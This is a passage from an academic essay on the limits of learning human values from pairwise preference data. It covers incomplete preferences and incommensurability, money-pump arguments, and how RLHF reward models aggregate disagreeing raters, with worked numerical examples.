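| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

More labels on questions like the first would only make the estimate of the sum a + b more precise. To estimate the two weights separately, a developer needs cases where accuracy and reassurance conflict.

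### Values and mistakes

Even in such cases, it may be unclear what a rater values. The second rater might choose false reassurance about the urine symptom because comfort matters more to them than accuracy, or because they want accuracy and mistake a calm, confident tone for a sign of it. A system trying to serve this rater should offer comfort if the first explanation is true and a correct warning if the second is.

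Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would turn that reward function into that behaviour, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

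Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and so never makes a mistake.
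- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always takes the worst available action.

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases takes a longer program than any of these. Each realistic account also has a counterpart of similar length in which the person wants the opposite but acts as if trying to avoid it. The paper describes these claims about simplicity as semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

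The Boltzmann choice model gives a simple example of the last problem. Its probabilities depend only on λ × U, the person's reliability multiplied by the utility of an option. Reversing both signs leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who usually chooses what they value looks exactly like one who usually chooses what they disvalue. Developers sensibly exclude the second possibility by assuming that λ is positive, but they cannot confirm this from the choices alone. The model also assumes that mistakes are random. If a rater regularly confuses confidence with accuracy, confident answers will get a higher fitted utility, as if the rater valued confidence.

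Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions about a person's goals or reasoning, which observation cannot supply. Attempts to clean up preference data also depend on such assumptions. Some economists propose leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others propose correcting preferences for bias. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone must first decide which conditions distort a choice and what an undistorted one would be.

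It may still be possible to learn what people value despite this result. People constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree in these judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which a system could perhaps use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, an idea known as resource rationality. This assumption favours explanations in which people make mistakes through haste or inattention over ones in which they work against their own goals. It may be enough to exclude the absurd cases, but a developer still has to add it to the data and defend it.

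### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning, when it works, recovers a person's preferences and not the rewards that helped to generate them. A utility function also puts values on one scale, which loses the hierarchy among them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions that keeps the different values separate for longer. It has three stages:

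1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure for each evaluative concept scores or ranks the options.
2. **Commensurate.** The person combines these results into an overall ordering that suits the context. Some pairs may stay unranked, because some values may have no common scale.
3. **Decide.** The person chooses an action on the basis of that ordering.

In the urine example, a rater would first judge the accuracy and tone of each response, then decide how much each quality should count for this question, and then choose. The second rater's preference for false reassurance could arise at any stage. They might misjudge which response is accurate, give accuracy too little weight, or click the wrong button. A developer would want to respond to each error differently, for example by hiring medical experts, rewriting the instructions or redesigning the page, but the label is the same in all three cases.

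The model is meant to describe human decisions. The paper does not claim that people go through every stage each time, because habit can store the results of earlier decisions. In one possible version, each concept has its own reward, and the second stage combines these rewards by a rule other than addition. For a medical assistant, the rule might choose the most reassuring response that meets a minimum level of accuracy.

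Someone would still have to specify the concepts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system might be unable to learn them from decisions alone. They suggest using language models, which learn from text how people apply words such as "helpful".

### Whether a reward model can learn the reasons

A defender of RLHF could reply that a reward model can already do much of this. It may represent accuracy and tone as features of a response and learn from the comparisons how much each contributes. On this view, the two medical questions reveal only a gap in the data. Suppose the developer adds the urine question and 73% of raters choose the accurate response. The difference a − b is then about 1. Since a + b is 2, the weights are 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for reassurance. The model can now predict that 62% of raters will choose the more reassuring of two accurate responses, although its training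 data included no comparison of that kind. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) makes a similar point about people's choices. A model based on properties can predict choices in situations that nobody has observed, because the same properties can appear in new combinations.

One comparison cannot identify the reason behind a choice, but a varied set can narrow down the possibilities. This is a good reply to the claim that comparisons can never carry information about reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in treating values as features but raise several objections. One is that many evaluative concepts are too complicated to be features. To judge whether a response is helpful, for instance, one has to estimate what the user is trying to do and then whether the response brings them closer to it. This objection seems weaker against reward models built from large language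 models, since the paper itself suggests that language models may capture much of what such concepts mean.

The objections to the final score are stronger. The score relies on the assumption that the values behind it can always be weighed against each other. It also trades one value against another without justification, even if it is based on the right features.

The data also present a practical difficulty when one reason affects the importance of another. The worked example gives accuracy and reassurance fixed weights, but a rater may welcome a reassuring tone in a correct answer and think it makes a wrong answer worse. Dietrich and List allow for such interactions in their general model and treat fixed weights as a special case. A neural network can represent interactions too, but it needs examples of the relevant combinations to learn them.

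Developers have to decide which combinations to collect. Edelman and colleagues point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so choosing among them requires some theory of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask about cases in which telling the truth would be unkind, but the researcher would need to understand integrity fairly well to choose these cases. Similarly, a developer who had not thought about the conflict between accuracy and reassurance would only by luck collect questions like the one about urine.

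### Reasons that people invent afterwards

Developers could also ask raters to explain their choices, but people's explanations are often unreliable. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their own judgments and offer a plausible theory instead. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, with the reasoning following later. The choice-blindness experiments are consistent with this, since participants gave reasons for choices they had not made. If people mostly invent their reasons, it is hard to see how their preferences could derive from them.

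Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons, which affect the preferences a person has, from normative reasons, which affect the preferences the person ought to have. A politician may support invading an oil-producing country because they expect the invasion to bring cheap oil. This reason explains the preference but does not justify it. If the politician later cites a respectable reason that played no part in the decision, that reason might justify the policy without explaining the politician's support.

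The argument from the two medical raters depends only on what causes their choices, so it holds even if the second rater does not know that tone influences them and sincerely claims to care about accuracy. The two raters will still disagree about the urine question, and developers could not tell this from their earlier labels. Evidence that people misreport their motives therefore does not weaken the argument. Misreporting does make the problem harder to fix, because developers cannot rely on raters' explanations for the missing information.

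The claim that people construct preferences from their values is easier to challenge. If values are considerations people consciously weigh, and conscious reasoning usually comes after the choice, the claim is often false as an account of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that reasons can still justify actions even if they seldom cause them. A system could then try to infer what would justify a person's behaviour and act on that.

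Some raters reward a medical assistant for false reassurance. To say that the assistant should not offer it, one needs a standard by which tone is a bad reason for choosing an answer. A full account of what caused the raters' choices would not supply that standard. The raters themselves might supply it by agreeing, on reflection, that accuracy should come first, but a justification that a person makes up on the spot may be no more stable than the choice it defends.

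One way to test a stated standard is to see whether raters keep to it when it conflicts with their own choices. A developer could ask raters, before any comparisons, what a good medical answer should do, and later show them the choices that conflict with what they wrote. Raters who then change the choice are treating the standard as a reason for choosing. The developer learns little more than the original label from raters who rewrite the standard each time to fit the choice.

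## Options that cannot be ranked

A rater can know which reasons matter and still be unable to rank two responses. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a eulogy for a father who was often absent. Response A is candid about his failings, while response B is warm and leaves them out. A rater may see the case for each and find neither better, without thinking them equally good. A reward model cannot represent that judgement, because two rewards are either equal or one is higher.

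The completeness axiom rules out options that cannot be ranked. It requires that for any two options x and y, a person finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both. Someone who accepts both statements is indifferent, while someone who accepts neither has incomplete preferences. Economists have long had doubts about this axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that it might be more realistic to allow for incomplete preferences, and the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1962 that completeness was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

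### How a gap differs from a tie

The small-improvement argument distinguishes options that cannot be ranked from options that are equally good. In the argument, a rater cannot choose between two responses, A and B. A is then improved slightly, for instance by fixing one clumsy sentence, and the rater clearly prefers the new version, A+, to A. If A and B had been equally good, A+ would also be better than B. A rater who still cannot choose between A+ and B therefore did not regard A and B as equal.

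The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern in 1986 as the mark of incommensurability. One of his examples compares a career in law with a career as a clarinettist. A slightly higher salary would improve the law career without necessarily making it better than the music career. The usual explanation is that the two careers offer different kinds of value, with no common scale for comparing them.

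The argument assumes that if two options are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other. This can fail when some differences are too small to notice. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who can taste the difference between one and three lumps of sugar in coffee, but not between one and two or between two and three. If this person likes sweet coffee and treats cups that taste the same as equally good, one lump equals two and three lumps beat one, but three do not beat two. The pattern matches the small-improvement argument, although the person has no conflict of values. This explanation does not fit the eulogies, because a rater can easily tell A, A+ and B apart. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the arguments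 need not show any obstacle to choosing rationally.

Philosophers disagree about how two options are related when neither is better and they are not equal. Raz thinks they can't be compared. Ruth Chang thinks they can be related in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. She compares Mozart's creativity with that of a very bad painter, and Mozart is plainly better. She then imagines the painter improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that a tiny step can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even if neither is better and they are not equal.

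Her argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and John Broome's rival account starts from that resemblance. He thinks "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and some versions of the candid eulogy are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the warm one. Fixing a sentence improves the candid eulogy slightly but leaves it a borderline case. On his view, it is indeterminate how the two eulogies rank, which does not mean that they cannot be ranked.

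*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) also mentions epistemicism, a minority view that either one option is better or the two are equal, but we do not know which. If this is right, a correct complete ranking exists even though raters cannot report it. On the other three accounts, even a rater who knew everything relevant about the eulogies could not give a single pair of numbers that ranked them correctly.

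### Experiments with gambles

Economists have looked for gaps in people's preferences using gambles, where they can change the odds by small, exact amounts. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave students in Maastricht 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. A student won €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had chosen. Students knew the mix in the first urn, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next, but not the mix in the second, which stayed the same. They could also say that they were indifferent, and then a fair random device picked the urn.

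Someone with complete preferences should use the indifference option at most once. If they value the unknown urn the same as a 43% chance of winning, they will choose the unknown urn when the known urn offers 40% and the known urn when it offers 45%. Someone who can only place the unknown urn's chance between 33% and 47% cannot rank the two urns when the known one offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and may say "indifferent" all three times.

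Of the 55 participants, Cettolin and Riedl analysed the 35 who did not make an obviously bad choice at either end of the list. Of these, 48% used the indifference option at least twice. Most of the repeat users did so in consecutive choices, as would be expected if they held a range of beliefs about the unknown urn. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced that urn with a sure €7.50, and 90% of participants used the option at most once. If carelessness had caused the repeats in the first experiment, it should have caused them here too. A third experiment raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. Participants then chose indifference at higher odds on the known urn, as would also be expected if their preferences had a gap.

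Some of these students might have enjoyed leaving the choice to chance. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further experiment designed to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. About half of the repeat users behaved as if they had incomplete preferences and about a third as if they liked randomising, while the behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Since roughly half of all participants were repeat users, incomplete preferences are the clear explanation for about a quarter of all participants.

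Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people directly whether they could rank pairs of options. Their 639 online participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so participants had no reason to guess.

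Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of comparisons. Even those participants gave the answer for only 3.3 of the 50 pairs on average. They took longest over these pairs. The two gambles in them tended to be relatively far apart, which counts against the idea that they were near-ties.

The two teams disagree about where gaps come from. Cettolin and Riedl attribute them to uncertainty about the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 43% of participants who were unsure of the odds gave "don't know" answers, as did 36% of those who felt certain. When they told other participants the exact odds, just as many reported gaps. They conclude that people were mainly unsure how much risk they wanted to take. This is closer to the eulogy case, where the difficulty is weighing two values.

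Participants also went through the same pairs without the options to say "the same" or "don't know". Their answers then contained far more intransitive patterns, and the missing options could explain about a third of them. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions, and treat this as a sign of hidden gaps in participants' preferences. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if people reversed each of 50 answers by accident just 6% of the time, about 95% of them would do so at least once. Reversals were most common on the pairs that other people said they could not rank, which is better evidence. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) likewise treats framing effects as evidence of gaps, arguing that people who can be led to state opposite preferences have no clear preference between the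 options.

None of these studies asked participants to compare pieces of writing. Gaps could be more common among long chatbot responses, since 76% of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reported a gap in a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles. But two responses may be easier to rank than two gambles if one of the responses contains an error.

### What a single reward does with a gap

Suppose raters who cannot rank the two eulogies pick one arbitrarily, so that each gets half the choices. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A and B the same reward, as it would for a tie. Suppose also that 95% of raters choose A+ over A, which puts A+ ahead by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Since A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that 95% of raters will also choose A+ over B. But if raters still cannot rank A+ against B, only about half will choose A+, because fixing a sentence does not settle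 whether the eulogy should be candid.

Collecting the missing comparison does not solve the problem. The table shows the best fit when all three comparisons have equally many labels:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Model fitted without A+ against B | Model fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 95% | 66% |

The second model gets every comparison wrong. It underestimates the clear improvement from A to A+, and predicts that raters prefer B to A although they were evenly split. More labels would not help, because no three rewards can reproduce these shares. Training then exaggerates the error. If the base policy gives A+ and B equally often, training it on the second model with an optimisation pressure of β = 5 produces a policy that gives A+ about 96% of the time.

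A single rater can produce the same difficulty. Someone forced to choose might pick B over A and later pick A−, a slightly worse version of A, over B. They also prefer A to A−, so their choices form a cycle. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that people with transitive but incomplete preferences may form such cycles when forced to choose. The reward model can only treat the cycle as noise.

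### Rankings that several utility functions share

Economists can represent a gap by using several utility functions instead of one. As Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the approach that Aumann began in 1962, a person has a set U of utility functions, and

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

Preferences that leave some options unranked can be represented by a set of utility functions. The person prefers one gamble to another if every function gives it a higher expected value, and has no ranking if the functions disagree. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over gambles can be represented this way if they satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness, which requires a person to be able to rank any two options.

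Suppose a rater scores the candid eulogy 8 for candour and 4 for warmth, and the warm one 4 and 8. The rater thinks candour should count for somewhere between 40% and 60% of the total, and finds no figure in that range more correct than another. With these weights, the overall scores are:

| Eulogy | Candour counts for 40% | Candour counts for 50% | Candour counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (warm) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
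| A (candid) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| A with 0.2 added to both qualities | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| A with 1 added to both qualities | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

Improving A by 0.2 leaves it behind B at one end of the range, so the rater still has no ranking. Improving it by 1 puts it ahead at every weight and settles the choice. A developer who used only the middle column would see a tie that any improvement to A would break. The set of functions also shows the size of improvement needed to settle the choice, which here is 0.8.

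This approach fits several of the philosophical accounts. Broome could regard each weight as one way of making "better" precise. Wang draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. He suggests giving an AI system several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when the models agree. Engineers already use similar methods when they are unsure which weights are correct, whereas in Wang's proposal no single set of weights is correct.

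Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it. Someone would have to choose the range of weights. If it is too wide, the system can rank almost nothing, and if it is too narrow, the gaps in its ranking disappear. The system also needs a way to act when its reward models disagree. It could ask a person, pick at random, or perhaps revise its own objectives, which he thinks might be dangerous.

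Dropping completeness may not be enough to describe how people choose. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices under uncertainty that violate both completeness and transitivity. A set of utility functions can leave some options unranked, but it never produces a cycle of strict preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* concludes that economists still lack a tested model of choice under uncertainty that allows both violations.

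### What choices can reveal

Developers would need to know where the gaps are before they could represent them, and Wang argues that they cannot learn this from preference data. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have been unable to rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in each case. An even split between two options is not evidence enough of a gap either, since it could also come from a tie or from uncertainty.

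Some developers keep their objectives separate and look for Pareto-optimal options. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Both eulogies qualify, since one has more candour and the other more warmth. Wang points out that Pareto optimality does not identify gaps either, because two equally good options can both be Pareto-optimal. So can two options where the choice is obvious, such as preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, since each does better on one objective.

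Wang's claim that choice behaviour cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality seems too strong. It holds for any single comparison, but a planned set of comparisons can show more. If 95% of raters choose A+ over A, while half choose B over A and half choose B over A+, a tie between A and B is a poor explanation. This is the small-improvement test, and Cettolin and Riedl's series of urns works on the same principle. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) also uses theory and an experiment to distinguish the two kinds of preference.

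His claim about uncertainty is more plausible. Raters who do not know whether the family would welcome candour might expect one eulogy to be much better without knowing which, and fixing a sentence would not help them decide. A developer could test this by telling raters what the family wants, just as Nielsen and Rigotti told some participants the odds. If raters still hesitate after learning that the family wants honesty, something else is causing the hesitation. However, when raters are unsure of their own values, the developer has no such fact to give them, and choices alone may not distinguish uncertainty from a gap.

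Wang also doubts that a questionnaire could offer the general public an "incommensurable" option, because distinguishing incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty takes careful conceptual work. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants handled a simpler option, "don't know", well. When a gamble was paired with itself, almost all of them answered "exactly the same" rather than "don't know". But 75% of those who did use "don't know" explained that they did not know which gamble they preferred, which could mean either that they had no ranking of the two or that they were unsure of the ranking they had. A "don't know" option can therefore separate hard comparisons from ties, but it does not show why a comparison is hard.

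### Whether rationality requires a complete ranking

If gaps in a person's preferences were irrational, developers might be justified in treating them as mistakes and filling them in. The main argument that they are irrational uses a money pump, a series of trades in which a person ends up paying for something they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* begins with an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each switch to a preferred contract, so after three switches the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

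The money pump for completeness uses a gap instead of a cycle:

1. A person has an offer of a legal job, A.
2. Someone proposes swapping it for a post in an orchestra, B. The person cannot rank the two, so they may accept.
3. The next proposal is to swap B for A−, the same legal job with a salary $500 lower. The cut is too small to settle the comparison with B, so they may accept again.

They now have A−, although they could have kept A, which they prefer. Unlike the academic, they never traded for something they preferred, so their preferences allowed the loss but did not require it.

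Gustafsson finds money-pump arguments for completeness compelling. He requires the person to know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality. His defence depends on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that only the options a person can still reach affect what it is rational to choose. A is no longer available when the last offer arrives, so if B and A− are unranked, the principle makes choosing A− as rational as keeping B. One might object that A− is a worse outcome for someone who could have had A. Gustafsson replies that, without limits on distinguishing outcomes by what the person could have had, any series of choices could count as rational.

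In 2023 Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions that may be false. An agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The person who gave up A for B would then refuse A− and keep B. Sami Petersen formalised this reply the same year, showing how an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses.

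The rule violates Decision-Tree Separability, because A still affects which options are allowed after it is no longer available. Gustafsson rejects the related idea of resolute choice, in which people avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan. Resolute choice is hard to defend in the academic's case, because the academic would have to refuse a contract they prefer. The person with a gap gives up nothing by refusing A−, since they do not prefer it to B. As long as their preferences are transitive, the rule also never leads them to choose a worse option over a better one, because if it forbids an option, it also forbids everything worse.

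Another objection is that the rule may gradually complete a person's preferences. After swapping A for B, they act as if B were better than A− and everything else they rank below A. Every later choice adds more such restrictions. After enough choices, they might behave just like someone with a complete ranking.

John Wentworth and David Lorell made a related argument in 2023. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a complete utility function and can veto any change. Suppose one trade would give the first member 3 units of utility and cost the second member 1, while another would do the reverse. Considered alone, each trade would be vetoed by the member who loses from it. If the members agree in advance to accept both, each gains 2. Even if only one trade will arise, and either is equally likely, the agreement gives each member an expected gain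 of 1. An agent that made all such agreements would act as if it were adding up its members' utilities with fixed weights, which produces a complete ranking.

This is a good reason to doubt that a capable agent would keep all its gaps. It is a weaker reason to think that having them is irrational, because the preferences do not determine the weights. In the example, the committee would accept both trades whether it counted the members equally or gave the first member twice the weight of the second. Two agents with the same gaps could therefore end up with different rankings, depending on the agreements they made or the options they met first. The restrictions from Thornley's rule also apply only to options that some past choice affects.

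Gustafsson showed that an agent with gaps in its preferences can lose to a money pump if it ignores the options it has turned down. Thornley and Petersen showed that remembering those options is enough to prevent the loss. The money pump therefore establishes completeness only if one already accepts that a rational agent must ignore them, and the threat of loss gives the agent a reason to remember them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise conclude that rational agents need not satisfy expected utility theory. According to the blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence presuppose completeness, so the dispute affects those axioms of the theory too.

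Even a successful money-pump argument would do little to justify a reward model, because it would show only that raters ought to have some complete ranking of the eulogies, not which one. Giving A and B equal rewards is only one way to complete the ranking, and it commits the developer to the view that any small improvement to either eulogy should be enough to settle the choice between candour and warmth.

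### When a complete ranking is close enough

A developer can accept all this and still use a single reward as an approximation. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* mentions mathematical and computational simplicity as a reason to keep assuming that preferences are complete. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices probably represent people's tastes fairly well in simple tasks, because pairs that people cannot rank are rare there. If 3% of the comparisons in a dataset involved such pairs, arbitrary answers to them would have little effect on the reward for the rest. The approximation should work well where one response contains an error or ignores the question. It may also do little harm where raters cannot rank two responses but would be content with either.

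Some systems have to choose even when their options cannot be ranked. A self-driving car selects a path many times a second, usually by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Wang accepts that handing every hard choice back to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. A set of reward models that often disagreed would be of limited use in such a car.

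The approximation is least reliable when training pushes hard on small differences between responses that serve different values. The model may then give nearly every user a candid eulogy, or nearly every user a warm one, because that kind was better phrased in training, although raters never preferred either approach. Unlike the car, a chatbot can ask the user which approach the family would want, or offer both drafts, but training that compares only finished eulogies does not reward it for doing either.

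Policy decisions can also leave time for a person to choose. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers. For each rule, they recorded the number of deaths, how unequal access was between regions, and how far the livers had to travel. They could discard any rule that another matched or beat on every measure. Among the remaining rules, improving one outcome meant worsening another, and the researchers left the choice to policymakers. A single score would have selected one rule, and the weights in that score would have set how many additional deaths to accept for more equal access.

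## Many people's judgments pooled into one score

A single score also has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. One rater may clearly prefer the candid eulogy and another the warm one, but a reward model trained on both raters' choices gives each eulogy one number. Standard training combines their preferences by an implicit rule, which few developers choose deliberately. Under idealised conditions, this rule ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

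### What the reward model learns when raters disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It can include the rater's identity, a passing mood that makes answers unstable, or the purpose of the question. In HH-RLHF, for example, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the input to a reward model trained on the combined data does not include which question each rater was answering.

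A reward model fitted to many people's pooled comparisons provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is each response's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an average win rate for each response that equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the response that wins more often must have the higher reward.

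Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A, and that everyone chooses according to their ranking:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The best fit gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's and predicts that only 42% of raters will choose A over B. If the base policy gives all three responses equally often, a policy trained with an optimisation pressure of β = 5 gives B 82% of the time and A 18%.

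The reward model puts B ahead of A only because the data include C, a response that nobody ranks first and everybody ranks below B. If a developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem with near-duplicates. A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, and the number of versions in the data can change the rewards even if nobody's opinion has changed.

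Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of the majority chose C over B, contrary to their real ranking, B's average would fall below 60% and A would win.

Other ways of collecting labels lead to different rules. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which puts A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF also follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison, as happened with most InstructGPT data. But one person's label may not match what most people would have chosen.

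### How much average welfare can be lost

A may not be the better response, even though most people prefer it. Suppose the 60% majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% minority value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If the majority instead value B at only 0.1 and the minority value A at 0.9, the average is 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B. Each person ranks the responses the same way in both cases, so the labels are the same too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context.

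In their example, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most users a small inconvenience but seriously harms a few. The researchers add that giving more weight to the most intense preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

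Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the average utility of the best available policy divided by that of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. Each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Boltzmann model, with λ as their reliability. The bounds below also assume unlimited comparisons on a single prompt, so they leave out errors in generalising to new prompts. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

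D = (λ/2) × (1 + exp(−λ)) / (1 − exp(−λ))

Gölz and colleagues suggest λ = 4.6. At that setting, a person choosing between a response they value at 0 and one they value at 1 picks the worse one only 1% of the time. D is then 2.34, so even the best method can guarantee only about 43% (1/2.34) of the achievable average utility.

Suppose 18.7% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With λ = 4.6, the first group choose A over an alternative 99% of the time and the rest choose the alternative 61% of the time, so the comparison splits evenly. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the data don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A has an average utility of 0.187, against 0.081 for any alternative. The loss arises because the minority's preference is ten times as strong but moves their choices only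 about four times as far from 50%.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound exactly. It fits no reward, and looks instead for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. RLHF does worse:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the base policy | Distortion when the policy must stay close to the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D (2.34 at λ = 4.6) | D |
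| RLHF | More than D, at most D² (5.5 at λ = 4.6) | Can grow exponentially with λ |

The exponential result comes from a constructed case in which nearly all comparisons involve a response that the base policy almost never gives. The KL limit keeps that response rare, so training in effect chooses between two others, whose rewards depend on how each did against the rare one. A tiny minority can then decide which of the two training favours. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the base policy itself. If a developer samples the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited.

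These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how much welfare real chatbots lose. Nash learning offers only the best available guarantee, and in the example with 60% and 40%, it would choose A even if B gave people 0.94 on average.

### When a majority is evidence

Average utility is the wrong standard if raters are answering a factual question. Raters' approval doesn't make a drug dose correct, but their agreement may be evidence that it is. The Marquis de Condorcet explained why in 1785 with his jury theorem, which assumes that one of two answers is right and that judges vote independently, each with the same chance above 50% of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

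Shared bias can remove this gain completely. Suppose every judge picks the more confident response, which is correct in 60% of cases. All 101 judges then vote the same way, so the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single judge. A weaker bias does less damage. Suppose misleading wording on a quarter of the questions reduces each judge's accuracy to 30%, and accuracy on the rest is 70%. The average is again 60%, but the majority is right on only about 75% of questions, however many judges vote. It is almost always wrong on the misleading questions, where a single judge would do better. The AI system can also create shared bias if it influences all its judges.

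The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Suppose 61 of 101 people choose response A over B. If the question is factual, the people judge independently, each is right 60% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, then the odds that A is correct are 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1. A developer should want a system that almost always gives A. If the question is one of taste, the same vote shows only that roughly 60% of people prefer A, and a system that never gave B would serve the rest badly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes scores A 0.42 higher than B in both cases.

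### Three roles for a rater

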